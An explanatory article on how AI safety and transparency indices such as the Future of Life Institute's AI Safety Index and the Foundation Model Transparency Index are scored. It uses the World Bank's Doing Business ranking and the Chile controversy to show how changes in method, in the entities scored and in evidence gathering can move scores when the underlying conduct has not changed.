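# Keeping AI Safety Indices Comparable and Independent

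## What is an AI safety index, and how is its score made?

An AI safety index is a published scorecard that compares AI companies, or governments, on how well they handle AI and its risks. The publisher checks each one against the same list of questions, turns the answers into a score or letter grade, and repeats this six months or a year later. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on extreme risks from new technologies, publishes one such index, which grades nine leading AI developers. Researchers at Stanford and several other universities run a similar index, the Foundation Model Transparency Index (FMTI). It covers only how much developers disclose about their foundation models, the large general-purpose systems behind products such as chatbots. Other organisations score companies' written safety policies, or how ready national governments are to use AI well.

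Each of these is a composite index, a single score that combines many separate measures of a quality too broad to observe directly. An outsider can observe, for instance, whether a company let independent experts test a model before release, or whether it pays people who report flaws. Each such measure is an indicator. The organisation that chooses the indicators, scores them and publishes the result is the producer. The companies or countries it scores are the rated entities, and each published round is an edition.

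### From many measures to one number

Economists were building composite indices long before anyone graded AI companies. The World Bank's Doing Business reports are a clear example of the arithmetic. Over 17 editions, the Bank ranked countries by how easy their rules made it to run a small or medium-sized firm. An external review panel's final report, *Doing Business* (Alfaro, Auerbach and colleagues, 2021), describes how the Bank turned thousands of questionnaires into one ranking.

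The choice of indicators largely determines what an index's score can mean. The World Bank's "ease of doing business" score counted things like the steps needed to register a company, get an electricity connection or pay taxes. For years it left out roads, ports and broadband, which firms depend on, so a country with terrible roads could still score well. The evidence matters as much. The Bank sent questionnaires to more than 15,000 local contributors, many of them in law firms, who estimated what an imaginary firm would face if it obeyed every rule. The scores therefore described the law on paper, even in countries where firms routinely ignored it.

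Those answers came in units that nobody can sensibly average: hours of paperwork, percentages of profit, counts of legal safeguards. To put them on a common scale, the Bank placed each country between a worst and a best figure:

normalised score = 100 × (worst − y) / (worst − best)

Here y is the country's raw figure. A country at the worst figure gets 0 and a country at the best gets 100. If tax paperwork takes a firm 600 hours a year in the worst country, 100 in the best and 200 in the country being scored, that country's score is 100 × (600 − 200) / (600 − 100), or 80. The formula also works where more is better. If a country has 9 of 15 possible safeguards, the worst figure is 0 and the best is 15, so both differences are negative, the signs cancel, and the score is 60. The score depends on two human decisions. The first is where to put the end points, which the Bank typically held constant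 over several editions, sometimes after dropping outliers. The second is which end counts as good. That is easy to decide for hours of paperwork but much harder for tax rates, where the Bank eventually set a floor so that countries with the very lowest rates earned no extra credit.

The Bank then took simple averages of the scaled measures. By 2020 it had 41, which it averaged into ten topics (it called them "indicators"), and it averaged the ten topics into a total. Paying Taxes, one of the ten, held four measures. If the country in the example cut its paperwork from 200 hours to 150, it would gain 10 points on that measure, 2.5 on Paying Taxes and 0.25 on its total. Equal averaging still gives measures different weights. Each measure in a topic of four carries a fortieth of the total, while a measure in a topic of two would carry a twentieth, regardless of its importance to a real firm.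 The Bank then ranked countries by their totals and published the ranking.

### Grades by expert judgement

The Future of Life Institute follows the same steps but leaves much of the weighting to its reviewers. The Summer edition of its *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, is the fourth, after editions in November 2024, July 2025 and December 2025. At the start of December 2026, the institute still listed it on its home page as the current edition.

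The institute's staff first pick the companies, mainly by looking at which developers have models near the top of Arena, a public leaderboard, and by making sure that North America, Europe and Asia each have at least one. In 2026 that gave Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI from the United States, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai from China, and Mistral from France. The staff then gather evidence on 37 indicators in six domains:

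- risk assessment, with six indicators, such as whether a company tests its models for dangerous capabilities;
- current harms, with nine, among them results on public safety benchmarks and the company's military work;
- safety frameworks, with four, on the published policies in which companies explain how they will manage severe risks;
- existential safety, with four, on plans for AI systems that match or exceed human abilities;
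- governance and accountability, with four, including protection for whistleblowers;
- information sharing, with ten.

Most of the evidence comes from public technical reports, policies, benchmark results and press investigations. The institute adds a survey of 35 questions, which five of the nine companies answered in 2026. The institute cannot check what companies report about themselves and has to assume that official statements are true.

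Seven outside experts in AI research and governance then read the evidence and give each company one grade, from A+ to F, in each domain that falls within their field. The grading sheets describe absolute standards, so a reviewer could in principle fail every company or pass them all. The indicators within a domain have no fixed weights, so one reviewer can count outside testing far more heavily than bug bounties, and another can do the opposite. The institute converts the letters to numbers on the scale that American universities use for grade averages, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F. It averages the reviewers' grades within each domain, and then averages the six domain scores.

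Each domain thus counts for a sixth of the overall score, whether it has four indicators or ten, and a full letter's improvement in one domain raises the overall score by about 0.17. The average also hides differences between domains. Anthropic's overall C+ in 2026 combines a B+ for information sharing with a D+ for existential safety.

This kind of judgement lets the panel assess things that no checklist captures well, such as whether a company's plan for controlling very capable systems is credible. But outsiders cannot recompute a grade. The Future of Life Institute keeps individual grades confidential, and even a reader with all the evidence on all 37 indicators cannot tell how much each one counted. It acknowledges a tension between expert discretion and consistency across reviewers and domains.

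### Points by checklist

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (FMTI; Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) takes nearly the opposite approach. It scores 13 companies on 100 indicators, each worth one point or none. For example, a company earns one point for disclosing the amount of computing power used in the model's final training run and another for disclosing the cost of building the model. Of the indicators, 34 cover the resources that go into a model, 30 cover the model itself and its release, and 36 cover how people use it afterwards. A company's score is the number of points it earns, so each of these three domains counts in proportion to its number of indicators.

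Seven of the companies wrote their own reports against the 100 indicators. The team compiled reports for the other six from public sources, using both human researchers and an AI agent to search. Two team members then separately marked each of the 1,300 pairs of company and indicator. They agreed on 89.4% of them and settled the remaining 138 by discussion. In the response phase that followed, the rated companies saw their draft scores and could correct or add evidence. IBM scored 95 out of 100, xAI and the image-model developer Midjourney scored 14 each, and the average was 41. This edition, published in December 2025, is the third and latest, and the team rewrote most of the indicators for it.

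Narrow yes-or-no questions make the scoring easy to check, and two independent scorers agreed 89.4% of the time, which is good for work of this kind. But the questions only cover what developers disclose. A developer earns the point for publishing its carbon emissions, however large they are, and earns nothing for careful safety tests it runs in private. A high FMTI score and a high grade from the Future of Life Institute are therefore evidence of different things, even for the same company in the same year.

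### Ratings of safety policies and of governments

SaferAI, a research nonprofit, rates AI companies' safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 weighted criteria, drawn largely from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 34% for Anthropic to 8% for Cohere, a Canadian developer. They reflect the companies' written commitments, which may differ from what the companies do. SaferAI updated its ratings in July 2026. The Future of Life Institute uses SaferAI's indicators and evidence for its own safety frameworks domain, though its reviewers do their own grading, so agreement between the two on frameworks is weaker confirmation than it would be if they used separate indicators and evidence.

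Similar indices score governments. Oxford Insights, a British consultancy, publishes the Government AI Readiness Index, and its eighth edition, by Iida, Rahim and colleagues (2026), covers 195 countries with 69 indicators grouped into six pillars. The index mainly measures how far a government can harness AI to benefit the public, so safety is only one part of it. According to UCLA's *Data Critique*, the previous edition used 40 indicators in three pillars and took simple averages at every level.

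### Score, grade and rank

Producers publish their results as scores, grades and ranks, which readers often treat as interchangeable. A score is an average, a grade is a letter assigned to a band of scores, and a rank is a position in the sorted list. The Future of Life Institute's Summer 2026 results show how far the three can diverge.

| Company | Score | Grade | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | 1 |
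| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | 2 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | 3 |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | 4 |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D− | 5 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D− | 6 |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | 7 |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | 8 |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | 9 |

A C+ is worth 2.3 on the institute's scale, and the published grades are consistent with giving each company the highest letter whose value its score reaches. OpenAI missed a C+ by 0.02 and got a C, the same grade as Google DeepMind, which scored 0.27 lower than OpenAI. Letter grades are easy to understand, but they can hide large differences in score and exaggerate tiny ones near a boundary.

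Ranks lose even more information. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud are one place apart, as are Google DeepMind and Meta, but the first pair's scores differ by 0.01 and the second pair's by 0.69. A company's rank also depends on the other companies' scores. All nine companies could raise their scores, but they could not all rise in the ranking, and a company whose score stays the same will rise if one above it falls below it. The Future of Life Institute grades companies against absolute standards but also reports that Meta moved from sixth place to fourth. The news agency AFP called the index a "semiannual safety ranking" in *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think tank warns* (Digital Journal, 2026). People have long disagreed about whether index producers should publish an overall grade or rank at all.

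### Who uses the scores, and why the trend often matters most

The rankings of Doing Business, a composite index, made front pages and featured in national election campaigns. Alfaro and colleagues cite a draft evaluation that counted 681 World Bank projects, worth $15.5 billion in lending, that used Doing Business as a justification, an objective or a measure of progress, or that the Bank had designed with the index's indicators in mind. The AI indices are younger, but they already have users beyond the press. Wan and colleagues report that the first FMTI, from 2023, contributed to the transparency rules for general-purpose models in the European Union's AI Act and to a bill in the US Congress. Iida and colleagues name national governments, UNESCO and the G20 among the users of their index. Stelling and colleagues expect ratings of safety frameworks to have four audiences: regulators checking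 whether a framework meets the law, investors judging their exposure, businesses that build on a company's models and may inherit its risks, and campaigners.

Many of these readers want to know whether things are getting better or worse. Stanford HAI announced the 2025 FMTI under the headline *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025). The American public radio station WKNO headlined its story on the following summer's review of AI companies *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026). Governments' results make news in the same way. Digital Watch's *Kazakhstan climbs global AI readiness ranking* attributes a rise of 16 places to stronger policies and digital infrastructure. Cruz's *Philippines improves seven spots in Government AI Readiness Index* (2025) also leads with the climb. Both stories cover the edition for which Oxford Insights widened its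 central question and replaced 40 indicators with 69, so neither rise is safe evidence that a government did anything differently. China's position also changed, from sixth in Cruz's story to eighth in the revised report that Oxford Insights issued in January 2026.

Changes in a composite score are easier to interpret than its level, which has no natural unit. An average of 41 out of 100 for transparency depends on which hundred questions the FMTI team wrote, and with easier questions the same companies would have scored 60 or 70. If the questions stay the same, the choice of questions matters much less when comparing editions, because a fall means that companies satisfied fewer of them than before, whatever one thinks of the list. Wan and colleagues say that the value of an index depends on its having several editions. The World Bank also focused on change, and each year its communications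 staff heavily emphasized the "top reformers", the countries that had climbed furthest.

The level of a score is informative when the producer ties it to a standard outside the index, as SaferAI does with aviation and nuclear power. Stelling and colleagues also calculate that a company adopting the best practices found among its peers would score 51%, against a median of 18%, which shows how much companies could improve by adopting practices already in use. But a reader who wants to know whether voluntary commitments are holding, or whether a new law has had any effect, needs the trend, which can be trusted only if the scoring method has stayed the same and nobody has improperly influenced it.

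Three things can make that evidence unreliable. The producer may cause a method break, a change in method that prevents new scores from being compared directly with old ones. Rated entities, which have money and reputation at stake, may press for better marks or learn to collect points without changing their conduct. The people who fund or run the index may also have a stake in the scores.

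## How can a score move when nothing it measures has changed?

A method break is easy to overlook because it can happen without anyone acting in bad faith. An index producer that improves its questions every year can publish steadily falling scores for companies whose behavior hasn't changed.

A hypothetical index has ten yes-or-no indicators worth ten points each, and a company that meets six of them scores 60. For the next edition, the producer keeps four indicators, of which the company meets three, and replaces the other six with stricter ones, of which it meets one. The company has changed nothing, but it now scores 40. The six discarded indicators had earned it 30 points and their replacements earn it 10, which explains the whole drop. A matched comparison, using only the four indicators in both editions, gives three out of four each time.

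Harder questions can also hide real improvement. Suppose the company had also begun to meet the last of the four retained indicators. Its published score would still have fallen, to 50, because the harder questions would have lowered it by 20 points and the better conduct would have raised it by only 10.

An average can also fall while every company's score stays the same. Two companies that score 60 have an average of 60. If the producer adds a third company that scores 20, the average becomes (60 + 60 + 20) / 3, or 46.7. A headline could accurately report a 13-point fall even though no company had done anything to cause it.

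### Six sources of change

An average score can change because conduct changed, or because the indicators, the weights and scaling, the set of rated entities, the way of gathering evidence, or the raters changed. The index's producer controls all of these except conduct. Their effects can interact. For example, a newly added entity might score 50 on the old questions and 20 on the new ones, so how much it lowers the average depends on which questions are used.

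Real change can raise or lower a score. Readers have the best grounds for believing a change is real when the indicators that moved kept the same wording, scaling and kind of evidence, and when an identifiable event explains the movement, such as a new law or a company withdrawing a policy.

New indicators and stricter criteria usually push scores down. Producers have little reason to keep questions that nearly everyone passes, and the rated entities have had no time to prepare for the replacements. The effect can be measured in Doing Business, because the World Bank scored one year's data under both the old and the new method whenever it made a major change. *On the Integrity of the "Ease of Doing Business" Indicators* (Morck and Shou, 2018), an outside audit, examined eleven such changes in the 2015 to 2017 editions. The average country's score on the affected topic fell after nine of them.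 The largest fall was 11.9 points out of 100, in Getting Credit.

A small change in the average score can hide much larger changes in individual countries' scores. When the Bank rewrote the hypothetical shipment it used to score Trading Across Borders, the average rose by 1.9 points, but the typical country moved 15.6 points up or down, and Kazakhstan moved 52.5. To detect a change in method like this, a reader has to compare the scoring criteria as well as the indicator names. In the 2015 edition, for example, Getting Credit kept its two checklists, but the Bank lengthened one from 10 points to 12 and the other from 6 to 8.

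Changing the weights favours whoever already does well on the indicators that gain weight, so there is no usual direction in which scores move. Some weights are also hard to spot. The Bank normally averaged the measures within a topic, but in Getting Credit it added a 12-point checklist on legal rights to an 8-point one on credit information, so legal rights counted one and a half times as much.

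The effect of changing the scaling bounds is easier to work out. In the earlier tax example, a country with 200 hours of paperwork scored 80 on a scale from 600 hours (worst) to 100 (best). If the producer moves the best figure to 50 hours, the country scores 73. If it instead moves the worst figure to 700 hours, the country scores 83. A reader can catch either shift by checking whether the raw figure, here 200 hours, has changed. The Bank fixed its end points from the 2015 edition onward, but its staff told Morck and Shou that they were considering new ones every five years, which would have made scores comparable only within each five-year period.

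An average tends to fall when a producer starts with the leading companies and later adds less prominent ones, and to rise when a weak entity leaves. Neither change affects the scores of the remaining entities unless the producer sets its scaling bounds by the best and worst performers. Ranks are more sensitive to newcomers. According to the World Bank's *The Development Effectiveness of the Use of Doing Business Indicators* (2022), the Doing Business index grew from 133 countries in its 2004 edition to 190 in its 2020 edition, so a country could have dropped dozens of places because of newcomers alone. But a newcomer pushes down only the countries it outranks. Shanta Devarajan, a senior director at the Bank, pointed out on a World Bank blog in 2018 that the index had added only one country in four years. That country was Somalia, which ranked last, so no other country lost a place. Readers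 can remove the effect on the average by recalculating it over the entities that appear in both editions.

How a producer gathers evidence matters most when it counts missing evidence as failure, as a transparency index does. A more thorough search then tends to raise scores, and a company that stops sending in its own information may lose points for practices it still follows. In other indices, it is harder to predict whether a change in evidence gathering will raise or lower scores. Starting with the 2015 edition, the Bank surveyed a second city in eleven large countries, including India and the United States, and averaged the two cities' scores, weighted by population. Those countries' scores could therefore move because of long-standing conditions in Osaka or Los Angeles. Signs that evidence gathering has changed include a different number of survey respondents, a new source in the methods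 section, and movement concentrated in the indicators that depend on one source.

Finally, raters differ in severity, so a new panel can push scores either way. If one of the Future of Life Institute's seven reviewers left and the replacement graded every company a full letter lower, each score would fall by about 0.14, seven times the margin by which OpenAI missed a C+ in 2026. A roughly equal shift for every company suggests a change in severity, although a real change across the industry would look the same. Readers could tell the two apart if the producer published individual grades or asked a former reviewer to grade the new evidence too.

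Judgement of this kind also enters indices that look mechanical. *Doing Business: An Independent Evaluation* (2008), by the World Bank's own evaluators, describes how Bank staff chose a figure for the cost of enforcing a contract in Spain. One informant put it at 15.1% of the disputed debt and another at 18.9%. The staff discounted the higher figure because it came from a large international law firm, and published 15.7%. They later revised it to 17.2%.

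### Why ranks jump when scores barely move

Ranks magnify all of these effects when scores are close together. Suppose 40 countries have scores spread evenly between 70 and 74. If a change of method lowers one country's score from 74 to 72 and leaves the others unchanged, that country falls about twenty places. Where scores are further apart, the same two-point drop might not change a country's rank.

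The economist Justin Sandefur, writing for the Center for Global Development, compared the Bank's 2017 report with the figures it later put on its website. The report gave India a score of 55.27 and ranked it 130th. The website gave 56.05 for the same edition, which would have put India 123rd. The Bank publicised India's rise from 130th to 100th in the 2018 edition, but seven of those thirty places came from its own 0.78-point revision of the 2017 score.

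The problem was already visible ten years earlier. The Bank's evaluators found that the Bank had changed 2,284 of the 5,600 data points behind its 2007 ranking after publication. Changes of method accounted for 56% of the revisions and corrections for the rest. The revisions altered the rank of 106 countries, of which 24 rose by ten places or more and 24 fell by ten or more. Ghana, which the Bank had celebrated as the ninth-best reformer of the year, dropped to nineteenth.

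Høyland, Moene and Willumsen (2009), in *The Tyranny of International Index Rankings*, estimated the uncertainty in each country's rank in the World Bank's Doing Business index. They treated each indicator as an imperfect signal of how friendly a country's rules were to business, so the more the indicators disagreed, the less certain the rank. More than 100 countries in the middle of the table were almost indistinguishable from one another. The Bank had praised Georgia for reaching 18th place, but the 95% range for its position ran from 14th to 60th. It had also praised Saudi Arabia, whose range ran from 18th to 74th, for reaching 23rd.

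Those ranges may be too wide, because they assume that all the indicators reflect one quality. If ease of paying taxes and ease of enforcing contracts are different things, a gap between a country's scores on the two is not measurement error. But even with perfect measurement, ranks are unstable when many countries have similar scores, and Alfaro and colleagues list this instability among the reasons that earlier reviewers gave for abolishing the Doing Business ranking.

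### Chile's rank under two presidents

Chile's experience shows how much damage a trend caused by changes in method can do. Between 2006 and 2018, its presidency alternated between Michelle Bachelet, a socialist, and Sebastián Piñera, a conservative. *How World Bank Unfairly Influenced its Own Competitiveness Rankings* (Zumbrun and Talley, 2018, *Wall Street Journal*) reported that Chile's Doing Business rank moved between 25th and 57th in that period, consistently worsening under Bachelet and climbing under Piñera. Chile ranked 34th in the 2014 edition, the last to use data from Piñera's term. After Bachelet returned to office in March 2014, it fell to 41st, then 48th, then 57th, before recovering slightly to 55th in the 2018 edition (Scroll.in, *Amid charges of political bias*).

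On 12 January 2018, Paul Romer, the World Bank's chief economist, told the *Journal* that the Bank had repeatedly changed its method in ways that were unfair and misleading. He promised to recalculate at least four years of rankings, could not defend "the integrity" of the process behind the changes, and offered "a personal apology to Chile". The reporters also attributed to Romer the graver suggestion that the political motives of Bank staff might have tainted Chile's results. Augusto Lopez-Claros, the former head of the group that produced the index, had once been a professor at the University of Chile, which added to the suspicion. Some of Bachelet's supporters argued that Chile's fall in the rankings had undermined investment and hurt their side's chances in the presidential election it had just lost.

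Four days later, in *My Unclear Comments about the Doing Business Report*, Romer withdrew the suggestion about motive, writing, "I have not seen any sign of manipulation of the numbers." He said the Bank had changed its methods "for solid reasons" and should have explained more clearly why Chile's rank fell. He left his post as chief economist before the end of the month.

The complaint about method still stood after the retraction because outsiders could check it. In *Chart of the Week #3*, published that same January, Sandefur and Wadhwa collected Chile's official ranks from the old reports, because the Bank had dropped them from its historical data. They then rebuilt the ranking for 2006 to 2018 using a fixed set of indicators and countries. The official ranks swung far more widely than the rebuilt ones, though Chile's laws had hardly changed. Sandefur and Wadhwa published their data and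 code. They also repeated the comparison for other countries and found a much smaller gap in most of them.

Romer's own recalculation, in the post *Doing Business — Updated 1-16*, covered fewer years and used only the variables available in all five editions from 2014 to 2018. On that fixed basis, Chile fell 5 places between the first edition and the last, compared with 21 in the published ranking. Romer warned that other fixed sets of variables would give other results, and the post contains an example. The Bank kept its method constant between the 2017 and 2018 editions, and Chile's published rank improved by two places. On Romer's variables, Chile's score rose between those editions but its rank fell, because other countries had improved too.

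The political pattern also depended on the method. Mother Jones' *Paul Romer Explains the “Doing Business” Ranking FUBAR* (2018) discusses a chart Romer posted in which Chile's rank, calculated with the old method, falls substantially under Piñera and then stays roughly flat under Bachelet.

### What the audit adds

In June 2018, Morck and Shou delivered the external review that the Bank had promised. Their figures separate changes in method from changes in conditions. The difference between a year's scores on the old and new methods shows the effect of the method alone, and the difference between that year's new-method score and the next year's score on the same method shows what changed in the country. The table applies this to the overall scores, and all years are edition years.

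| | Chile | Average country |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 data, original method | 72.8 | 61.2 |
| Effect of the 2015 method changes | −1.0 | −0.9 |
| Change in recorded conditions, 2014 to 2015 | +0.1 | +0.8 |
| Effect of the 2016 method changes | −1.0 | −1.1 |
| Change in recorded conditions, 2015 to 2016 | +0.3 | +0.5 |
| Effect of the 2017 method changes | −0.7 | −0.3 |
| 2016 data, 2017 method | 70.4 | 60.2 |

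Changes of method lowered Chile's score by about 2.7 points, while its recorded conditions improved by 0.4, so anyone who took the falling score as evidence that business was getting harder there was wrong. (The figures in Chile's column differ from the total by 0.1 because of rounding.)

Each yearly effect is the net result of larger changes that partly cancelled out. In the 2015 edition, a longer checklist cut Chile's Getting Credit score by 18.8 points, and a new measure of shareholders' rights cut its Protecting Minority Investors score by 6.7. A new measure of insolvency law raised its score on another topic by 15.5. The net loss was 10 points, which becomes the 1.0 in the table when averaged over ten equally weighted topics. Two years later, new questions about tax refunds and audits lowered Chile's Paying Taxes score from 83.6 to 77.1. The Centre for Financial Accountability, a campaign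 group, reported that Chile's rank on that topic fell from 33rd to 120th.

The table also suggests that changes of method don't explain all of Chile's fall. The average country's recorded conditions improved by 1.3 points over the same period, against Chile's 0.4, so Chile was losing ground to other countries, which fits with the 5 places it lost in Romer's recalculation. The changes of method lowered Chile's score by only 0.4 points more than the average country's, which seems too little to explain the other 16 places. The likely explanation is that a country's rank depends on how its score compares with those just above and below it, rather than with the average. Each year's changes moved a typical country's overall score by about 1.6 points, up or down, which is enough to reorder countries whose scores are close together.

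Devarajan defended the Bank in the Center for Global Development's *Wrong Criticisms of Doing Business* (2018). He said the new indicators, which covered matters such as the reliability of electricity and the treatment of women, followed an external panel's 2013 advice, and that changes in rank caused by better methods were not a valid criticism. Sandefur agreed that the changes were purposeful improvements, but replied that comparisons across them were still comparisons of unlike things. The two positions are compatible, because better questions measure a country more accurately today but make its score harder to compare with last year's unless the producer rescores the old data.

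### What remained of the accusation about motive

Morck and Shou also tested for manipulation. They compared the original questionnaires with the Bank's database for Chile and twelve other countries, most of them chosen because changes of method had strongly affected them. They also recalculated the scores by hand for the 2015 to 2017 editions, and found no discrepancies in either check. They asked the staff to justify every change of method and found each justification reasonable.

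That kind of check can establish that the staff applied their method faithfully. It is weaker evidence about why they chose the method, since anyone who had picked indicators to hurt Chile could also have offered a sensible reason for each one. The pattern of effects is more helpful. Eight of the eleven changes lowered Chile's score, but nine lowered the average country's. Relative to the average, Chile gained from four changes and lost from seven, with a net loss in its overall score of 0.1 points in 2015, a gain of 0.1 in 2016 and a loss of 0.4 in 2017. Someone trying to lower Chile's score could have done so far more efficiently.

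Sandefur and Wadhwa also thought a conspiracy unlikely, but they objected that the staff could see how a proposed indicator would affect each country before adopting it. They argued that the team would surely have rechecked a change that sent Chile to first place, yet it let a fall to 57th stand. Choices made with the results in view can distort an index even if no one intends to favour or punish a particular country. Sandefur and Wadhwa contrasted this with the growing practice among economists of committing to a method before looking at the data.

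The verdict on Chile does not clear the index as a whole. In 2020 the Bank acknowledged that staff had altered data for other countries in the 2018 and 2020 editions. Alfaro and colleagues, a panel that included Sandefur, distinguish this from Romer's complaint.

Morck and Shou were nonetheless troubled by the effects of frequent, well-meant changes to the index. Voters could reward or punish a government for a change in rank that its policies had not caused. And after the Chilean affair showed politicians that a rank can fall for technical reasons, a government that really was making things worse could blame the method.

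## Do recent falls in AI companies' scores show real decline?

The recent falls partly reflect real decline. The average score in the Foundation Model Transparency Index (FMTI) fell by 17 points between its 2024 and 2025 editions, but about two thirds of that fall came from a change in which companies were scored. Some developers did stop publishing information they used to publish, and the best evidence of this is their disclosures, which readers can compare directly. In the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, the three leading companies' scores hardly changed between December 2025 and July 2026. xAI and DeepSeek lost about half a grade point each, for reasons the published material only partly explains.

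### Seventeen points, six points or two

Wan and colleagues report average scores of 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 40.69 in 2025, and in their abstract they describe the 2025 figure as a reversal of the progress made in 2024. Later in the paper, they caution that the indicators, the companies, the reporting method and the models they scored had also changed. Stanford HAI's headline about the results reported a decline without this caveat.

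The average FMTI score would have dropped sharply from 2024 to 2025 even if every developer had kept disclosing what it disclosed before, because the set of developers changed. The FMTI team scored 14 developers in 2024 and 13 in 2025, and only nine appear in both editions. The five that left had averaged about 63 points and included the top scorer of 2024, with 85. The four that joined were DeepSeek (32), Alibaba (26), xAI (14) and Midjourney (14), which averaged 21.5. Some companies refused to take part, and the team excluded any that had released no foundation model in 2025. It added Chinese developers because they had become too important to leave out.

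A matched comparison keeps only the nine companies that appear in both editions.

| Company | 2024 | 2025 | Change | Who wrote the 2025 report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 64 | 95 | +31 | IBM |
| Writer | 56 | 72 | +16 | Writer |
| Amazon | 41 | 39 | −2 | Amazon |
| Anthropic | 51 | 46 | −5 | FMTI team |
| Google | 47 | 41 | −6 | Google |
| AI21 Labs | 75 | 66 | −9 | AI21 Labs |
| OpenAI | 49 | 35 | −14 | OpenAI |
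| Meta | 60 | 31 | −29 | Meta |
| Mistral | 55 | 18 | −37 | FMTI team |
| Average | 55.3 | 49.2 | −6.1 | |

AI21 Labs' score of 75 is its 25 points from 2023 plus the 50 it gained in 2024. For 2025, Wan and colleagues give two scores each for Anthropic (43 and 46) and Meta (28 and 31). The table uses the higher scores because they reproduce the published average of 40.69. Using the lower ones would lower the nine-company average by less than a point.

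The overall average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40.7 in 2025. The nine companies scored in both years fell 6.1 points on average, from 55.3 to 49.2. The other 11 points or so came from the change of companies, because the five developers that left had raised the 2024 average and the four that joined lowered the 2025 average.

The remaining 6.1 points include the effect of a change in how the team gathered evidence. In 2024 every developer wrote its own report against the indicators. In 2025 Anthropic and Mistral did not, so the FMTI team compiled theirs from public sources. This affects scores a great deal. In 2025 the seven companies that wrote their own reports averaged 54, and the six whose reports the team compiled averaged 25. A company writing its own report can disclose things that outsiders can't find, such as an organisation chart. For 59% of the "upstream" indicators, which cover data,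 computing power and other resources that go into a model, only companies that wrote their own reports earned any points. Mistral had 15 upstream points in 2024 and none in 2025.

Companies that decline to write a report may also be more secretive in general. Wan and colleagues checked this using six indicators that a missing report should not affect, because they depend on things that are public by nature, such as terms of use or downloadable model weights. Companies with their own reports earned 4.6 of the six points on average, and the rest earned 3.5. So companies without reports do disclose less, but this gap is much smaller than the twofold gap in total scores.

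Dropping Anthropic and Mistral leaves seven companies that wrote their own reports in both years. Their average score fell from 56.0 to 54.1.

That figure probably understates the decline. Five of the seven companies lost points, and large gains by IBM and Writer nearly cancelled the losses. Google, the middle company of the seven, lost six. Leaving out Anthropic and Mistral also removes a change that Wan and colleagues count as a step backwards in itself, since a company that stops writing reports has become less forthcoming. In 2024, 14 of the 19 developers they approached agreed to write one. In 2025, 7 of 23 did. (Anthropic still had long exchanges with the team about its draft scores, so the line between taking part and staying out is blurry.)

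### Harder questions, and a few easier ones

Only nine of the 100 indicators in the 2025 edition are identical to earlier ones. The team derived another 36 by rewriting, splitting or merging old ones, and the other 55 are new. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), a summary page by Stanford CRFM, the research centre that hosts the index, states that this is the first edition in which the indicators changed. The page lists the 17-point fall first among its findings and shows further down how the nine returning companies moved.

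Many of the rewritten indicators are stricter. A developer used to earn a point for clearly describing several things its model could do, even in terms as vague as "text generation". Now it has to list the abilities it deliberately trained for in the last stage of development. It must also publish the code and prompts to earn a point for a test that outsiders can reproduce. The new indicators cover topics such as training data generated by AI models, the company's organisation chart and its promises to governments.

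Some changes made points easier to earn. The team used to ask about every source of training data and now asks only for the five largest. A developer that rents computers from a cloud company and doesn't know how much electricity its training run used can now earn the point by saying so and naming the company that does know.

The net effect of these changes on scores is unknown because the FMTI team published no overlap edition, which would have scored one year's disclosures under both sets of indicators. Experience elsewhere suggests that the changes lowered scores. In the World Bank's Doing Business index, nine of the eleven method changes that auditors examined lowered the average score for the topic concerned. If the FMTI's new indicators lowered companies' scores by about six points on average, they would explain the entire matched fall. Rewriting or replacing 91 of 100 indicators could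 easily have an effect of that size.

Harder questions do less to explain why companies' scores diverged. IBM and Meta scored within four points of each other in 2024 and 64 points apart in 2025, and both wrote their own reports in both years. IBM gained in all three parts of the index (resources, the model itself, and how people use it), while Meta lost in all three. A real divergence in the companies' practices is more likely than an accident of wording, which would have had to affect the whole index to produce this pattern. The new questions may still happen to suit IBM, which sells to businesses that want this kind of documentation.

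### What companies stopped disclosing

The tightest comparison in the paper holds both the companies and the indicators fixed, using the returning companies and the nine unchanged indicators. Wan and colleagues do not compute an average from it. They compare what each company wrote from one year to the next, and they report several losses from this and similar comparisons:

- OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as the provider of its computing power in 2024 and named nobody in 2025. Nine of the 13 companies disclosed their provider that year, which made it by far the most widely met of the upstream indicators.
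- AI21 Labs gave the size of its training data in 2024, as 1.2 trillion tokens (the word fragments that models process), and gave no figure in 2025. It also stopped disclosing the computing power, electricity and carbon emissions that went into training.
- Meta stated in 2024 that it had trained its model on 16,000 Nvidia A100 chips. In 2025 it named the type of chip and the total hours of use but left out the number of chips.
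- Meta had also described, in the technical report for its Llama 2 model, the kinds of behaviour it tried to prevent. It published no such description for Llama 4, and no technical report either.

These losses are the strongest evidence of real decline in the FMTI, because rewording a question cannot make a company withhold the name of its cloud provider. However, the FMTI selected them to illustrate companies going backwards, so they do not show how common such losses were. Some also depend on which product the team scored. Mistral lost the point for open weights because the team scored Mistral 7B, which anyone can download, in 2024 and the closed Medium 3 in 2025. That is a real change in the company's flagship, but it does not mean Mistral had stopped releasing open models.

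A table of nine companies by nine indicators would show whether losses outnumbered gains. The project's public data repository, Foundation Model Transparency Index, has every developer's score on every indicator for the 2024 edition, so an outsider with the matching 2025 scores could build this table.

### Was 2024 the unusual year?

The 2024 average is a high starting point for any trend, partly because the team changed how it collected information. That edition used the same 100 indicators as the first, but the team asked companies for reports instead of relying only on what they had already made public. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani et al., 2025) reports that developers disclosed information on an average of 16.6 indicators that had not been public before. The public did learn more, since the team published the reports. But companies disclosed much of this information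 only because the team asked, so the gain can disappear if they stop answering.

Six companies appear in all three editions: AI21 Labs, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Their average score was 35.8 in 2023, 53.8 in 2024 and 43.0 in 2025. Wan and colleagues say transparency has returned to its 2023 level, but these six companies kept about 7 of the 18 points they had gained.

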